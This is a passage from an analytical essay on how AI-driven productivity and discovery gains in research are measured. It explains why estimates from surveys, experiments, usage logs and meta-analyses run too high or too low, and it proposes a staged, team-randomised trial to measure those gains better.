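Mestre's suspicion is hard to test because a little guidance from a researcher can contribute a lot to a discovery. A biologist who tells 950 agents to look for anything unusual in viral DNA has left nearly everything to them. If she tells them to look for reverse transcriptases next to repeated sequences, she has made much of the discovery herself, though that instruction also fits in a sentence. If the agents return 200 oddities and she recognises the one worth announcing, her judgement was essential, even though the agents would have done almost all of the work recorded in a log.

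Even a complete record might not be enough to divide the credit between researchers and AI. For example, a biologist might find two promising systems a year by herself, the agents might find one without her, and together they might find 12. Adding the agents then raises her total by ten, and adding her raises theirs by 11, so their contributions sum to 21 when there are only 12 discoveries. This problem arises whenever people and AI produce more together than the sum of what they would produce separately, and the production function doesn't solve it.

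A speed gain is no easier to calculate. The Copenhagen team's four years are about 1,700 times as long as the 21-hour search, but that ratio doesn't measure how much AI sped up the research. The team presumably spent much of the four years trying to understand the enzymes, while the 21 hours exclude the time Anthropic's scientists spent preparing the search and judging its results. If the team was about to publish, the finding would soon have been public even without Claude.

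Anthropic could make its claim easier to judge by publishing the exact instructions, every candidate the agents proposed and the number of searches that found nothing. Other biologists could then give the same instructions to new agents, and vary them to see how much the wording mattered. A fairer test of whether agents can replace biologists would use a problem that nobody had worked on, and randomly assign similar searches to agents alone, biologists alone and biologists with agents.

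## How the estimates go wrong, and by how much

Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Programmers withhold tasks from experiments, successful firms adopt AI first, laboratories count candidates regardless of quality, and nobody could verify the data behind the MIT preprint. Other errors can affect almost any estimate. Of these, a change in which tasks people do is probably the biggest reason for very large gains.

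### Twice as fast but only 16% more valuable

A hypothetical researcher's core work produces one unit of value an hour, or 40 units in a 40-hour week. AI cuts the time her core work takes by 10%. She also uses AI to build two dashboards, each of which takes an hour and is worth two units. Without AI, each dashboard would have taken 20 hours, so she would not have built them.

The dashboards leave her 38 hours for core work, which now produces 38/0.9, or 42.2 units. With four more units from the dashboards, her week is worth 46.2 units, a value gain of 1.16. Without AI, the same work would have taken her 42.2 hours for the core work and 40 for the dashboards, so her speed gain is 82.2/40, or 2.06. She could accurately report either figure.

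A third figure comes from timing only the work she did before she had AI. That took 40 hours and now takes 36, a gain of 1.11. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three figures come in a fixed order:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

An estimate based on the tasks a worker did before AI is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. An estimate based on the tasks she does with AI is too high because it assumes that she would have spent 40 hours on dashboards without it. Economists use the same reasoning for the cost of living, whose measured rise depends on whether they price last year's shopping or this year's.

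The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the value gain widens as AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code, and needs a balance of both. If AI doubles his speed at code but not at documents, the value gain is between 1.33 and 1.5 times. If code changes that used to take five hours take one hour with AI, the value gain is 2.24 times, with bounds of 1.67 and 3.

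In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ranking and show that the speed gain on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. If each dashboard would have taken 200 hours without AI, the researcher's speed gain would be 11, but her value gain would still be 1.16. They argue that if someone never did a task before AI, it was probably worth little compared with the time it would have taken. But this only sets an upper limit on the task's value. A dashboard that takes 20 hours without AI must be worth less than 20 units, or she would have built it anyway. If each were worth 15 units, her value gain would be 1.81, not far below her original speed gain.

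The ranking can fail when people misjudge how much AI helps, as METR's programmers did, or choose tasks to learn the tool. In METR's survey, the median gain was larger for speed than for value, which fits the ranking, though the gap was smaller than METR had expected. Some respondents may have had speed in mind when they answered the value questions, which would make those answers too high as well.

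Estimates from usage logs can go wrong in the same way. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that Claude could raise productivity by roughly 17%, because people use it for about 11% of work and it cuts the time for those requests by 80%. METR objects that the 80% applies only to the requests people bring to Claude. A translator may finish one paragraph five times as fast with Claude but gain much less on the rest of her translating.

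### Surveys and experiments compared

Surveys usually give higher figures than experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is error. METR knows of only one study that collected both kinds of estimate from the same people on the same measure, its own first programming experiment, in which programmers overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points. That is the best available figure for the error in self-reports, but it comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools.

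Most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were better. Some of the gap between their estimates may therefore reflect real progress in the tools.

Time saved also doesn't always lead to more output. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in which AI users reported saving an average of 3.8% of their working time. Those who saved more time were hardly more likely to produce more, and some of the saved time went to leisure at work. Few of the workers surveyed were researchers, but the same could happen in a laboratory. If AI saves a chemist four hours in a 40-hour week and she spends two of them relaxing, her output rises by 5.6% instead of 11%.

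### Colleagues without the tool

An experiment inside a company compares people who have an AI tool with colleagues who don't. If the colleagues pick up some of the benefit, the estimate will be too low. Say the tool raises its users' output from 100 to 120, and their colleagues' output rises from 100 to 105 because they borrow the users' code and ideas. The estimated gain will be 14% instead of 20%.

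*The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests this could happen if people who adopt AI become more useful sources of knowledge and colleagues turn to them more. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) raises a similar concern about scientists, since an author who doesn't use AI may benefit from a co-author who does. Leaving out everyone with such a co-author creates another problem, because the remaining authors tend to be less well connected.

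*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) tested whether Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for office software, had different effects on workers whose close colleagues also had it. It found no significant difference. But even in the group with more such colleagues, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

Comparing AI users with colleagues who don't use it can also overstate the gain, because the users' extra output can take up their colleagues' time. Merola et al. cite research in which programmers with AI contributed more code, but their teams needed longer discussions to coordinate it. If users produce 10% more and their colleagues produce 5% less because they are reviewing the extra work, comparing the two groups shows a gain of 16%, but a company with equal numbers of each has gained only 2.5%.

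Some people in the comparison group may use AI anyway. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot.

### Learning, forgetting and rework

A short trial can miss a gain that takes practice. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought a complete novice would show little benefit at first but might succeed at the same task after six months with the tools. If a chemist produces 10% less in her first month with AI and 20% more in every later month, a one-month trial will show a 10% loss, while a one-year trial will show an average gain of 17.5%.

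A short trial can also miss a loss of skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI, then took tests without it. Those who had used AI scored higher immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them. Access to AI was randomly assigned, but students presumably chose how to use it, so those two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

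Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of people learning to program. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't when they could use it in the exam. When they couldn't, they scored 0.06 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company might not notice that the advantage disappears without AI until a researcher has to find a mistake the AI missed.

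AI can also create work for people whom a study doesn't time. Suppose it cuts a chemist's task from 40 hours to 30, but a colleague then spends three hours correcting the result. Timing only the chemist gives a gain of 1.33, while timing both gives 1.21. Many of the scientists in Google's survey spent a good part of their saved time checking.

Counting output without grading it has a similar effect. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 1,161 estimates from 41 studies of AI at work. After adjusting for other differences, they found average gains of 22.5% in quantity and 8.0% in quality, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

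### Choosing the analysis

The same estimates give different averages depending on how researchers combine them. The simple average of Coupé and Wu's 1,161 estimates is 26.2%. If we assume that every study measures the same true effect, the most precise estimates get much more weight and the average falls to 1.5%, but that assumption is implausible for such different kinds of work. Coupé and Wu's preferred method allows the effect to vary and treats estimates from the same study as related. It gives 16.7%, and the other more reasonable methods give up to 20.4%.

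*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) measured how much analysts' choices matter in 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. If research on AI is similar, the direction of a result is more reliable than its size.

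These choices make estimates less certain, but not necessarily too high. They lead to exaggerated estimates when researchers try several analyses and report the most striking one.

### Sponsors and missing studies

Many of the largest experiments involve a company that sells the tool. Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker, GitHub, was one of three companies whose experiments covered 4,867 programmers in total. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which reports those experiments, gives a standard error of 10.3 percentage points for the 26% gain, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. It also describes each of the three experiments as noisy.

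A seller can influence a result without falsifying anything, by choosing the tasks and participants and deciding whether to publish. Yet Figma reported that it had not shown an overall saving for designers, and the trial that used accounts donated by Anthropic found no increase in papers. It is unknown how much sponsorship inflates the results of the average AI study.

Estimates can also go wrong because some studies go unpublished. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. A contract can guarantee the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a company for access may not be able to insist on such a contract.

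Luck can greatly inflate the estimated gain when companies publish only their best results. Suppose a tool's true gain is 5%, and a company runs five small pilots, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If it publishes only the highest estimate, it will report a gain of about 17% on average.

Statisticians look for missing studies by checking whether imprecise studies find larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when their results were impressive. Coupé and Wu found a strong link of this kind. Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study cut the average gain from 16.7% to 7.4%. A second version of the correction, which uses the square of the standard error, left it at 16.7%. They prefer the second version and conclude that publication bias is not a major factor, but 7.4% deserves to be taken seriously because the link in the first test was strong.

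Small studies could also find larger effects because they use simpler tasks. Maier and colleagues found a similar pattern among studies of programmers, but a method for estimating the number of missing studies suggested that none were missing. Publication bias is still a reasonable suspicion, because Gechert and colleagues found significant bias in 17 of 24 economics meta-analyses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that when social scientists repeat a study, the effect is typically less than half its original size.

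### Results about old models

Studies take so long that many of their results describe tools people no longer use. Such estimates are usually too low for current tools, at least if better models are more helpful. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, programmers worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it. In late 2025, the figure for ten of the same programmers was 1.22. That would be an improvement of about 45%, but METR considers the later data unreliable. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone citing the first result even three months later would be making a mistake.

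Models can also change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model refused more requests after an update. If participants start at different times, some will then be using a different tool.

### Why the errors don't cancel

| Source of error | Usual effect on the estimate | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Treating speed on new tasks as value | Too high | 2.06 instead of 1.16 in the dashboard example |
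| Timing only old tasks | Too low | 1.11 instead of 1.16 in the same example |
| Self-report | Too high | About 40 percentage points in METR's first experiment |
| Colleagues who learn from users | Too low | 14% instead of 20% in the example |
| Short trials | Either | Depends on practice and loss of skill |
| Untimed checking and rework | Too high | 1.33 instead of 1.21 in the example |
| Choice of analysis | Either | 16.7% to 20.4% with Coupé and Wu's more reasonable methods |
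| Sponsorship | Probably too high | Unknown |
| Selective publication | Too high | 16.7% instead of 7.4%, by one correction |
| Old models | Too low for current tools | Perhaps 45% between early and late 2025 for METR's programmers |

The average estimate can still be wrong when there are errors in both directions. Suppose a study finds a gain of 1.3, and some of its flaws could have inflated the result by up to 50%. The true gain is then between 0.87 and 1.3. If other flaws could have lowered the result by up to 20%, the range becomes 0.87 to 1.63. The second set of flaws makes the true gain less certain, and there is no reason to assume it is in the middle of the range.

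Surveys about speed are mainly prone to errors that inflate the estimate, while experiments on old tasks with old models are mainly prone to errors that deflate it. An average of the two would depend on how many of each were published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the related point that a careful measurement of a badly chosen outcome is "a credible answer to the wrong question".

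### A more convincing trial

A good trial would give an AI tool to whole teams in random order. A chemical company with 60 teams of ten researchers could give it to 20 teams immediately, 20 more after six months and the rest after a year. Close colleagues would mostly have the same access, which limits spillovers. Everyone would get the tool eventually, so fewer people would probably refuse to take part. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often introduce new technology in stages anyway, so working with academics on the order need not cost much. The MIT preprint described a rollout much like this one, which is a good reason to have an outsider set the random order and keep the list of teams.

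Assigning teams makes the estimate less precise, because teammates' results tend to rise and fall together. The number of participants is in effect divided by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates. If ρ is 0.1, the company's 600 researchers provide about as much information as 316 people working independently.

Before the draw, the researchers would publish their main outcome and how they planned to analyse it. That outcome might be the number of materials that pass a fixed set of tests, divided by the full cost of salaries, testing and AI. Graders would receive coded samples and reports rewritten in one style, so they couldn't tell which teams had used AI. The participants would still know, and their expectations might affect how they worked.

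Following the work to a prototype or sale is much harder, because every team has the tool after a year. Researchers could still compare the first and last groups several years later, but that would measure only the benefit of getting AI a year earlier. The company could instead keep AI out of some projects until they finished, if its staff agreed.

Prototypes are also rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase at the usual standard of significance, a trial would need about 430 prototypes without AI and 520 with it, even if each succeeded or failed independently. Thirty teams without AI, each producing two prototypes a year, would take about seven years to produce 430. Several companies would probably have to run the same trial and pool their results.

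An outside auditor should have access to the raw laboratory and spending records, even if the company can't publish them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that an independent party check that the analysis code produces the reported results and that the plan predates the data. This would also catch honest mistakes. The same paper cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code contain significant coding errors.

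METR (2026) describes the practical difficulties of a trial of AI help for 153 novices doing laboratory work. The trial lasted eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year on it. Four leading AI models came out while it was running. METR reports that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and proposes a new trial about every six months.

Many more new models would come out during a trial lasting several years. Keeping one version throughout would give a clear estimate of its effect, but the tool would be obsolete by the end. Giving each new version to every team with access at the same time would measure the effect of AI as it improves, which is probably what a company wants to know.

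No company seems to have announced such a trial in a materials or drug laboratory. The trial of Claude Code among social scientists comes closest in some ways, but it assigned the tool to individuals, and their work doesn't lead to products. METR is redesigning its programming experiment and wants to survey the same technical workers again. Those workers have already forecast their value gain for March 2027, so METR could at least compare that forecast with what they report then.
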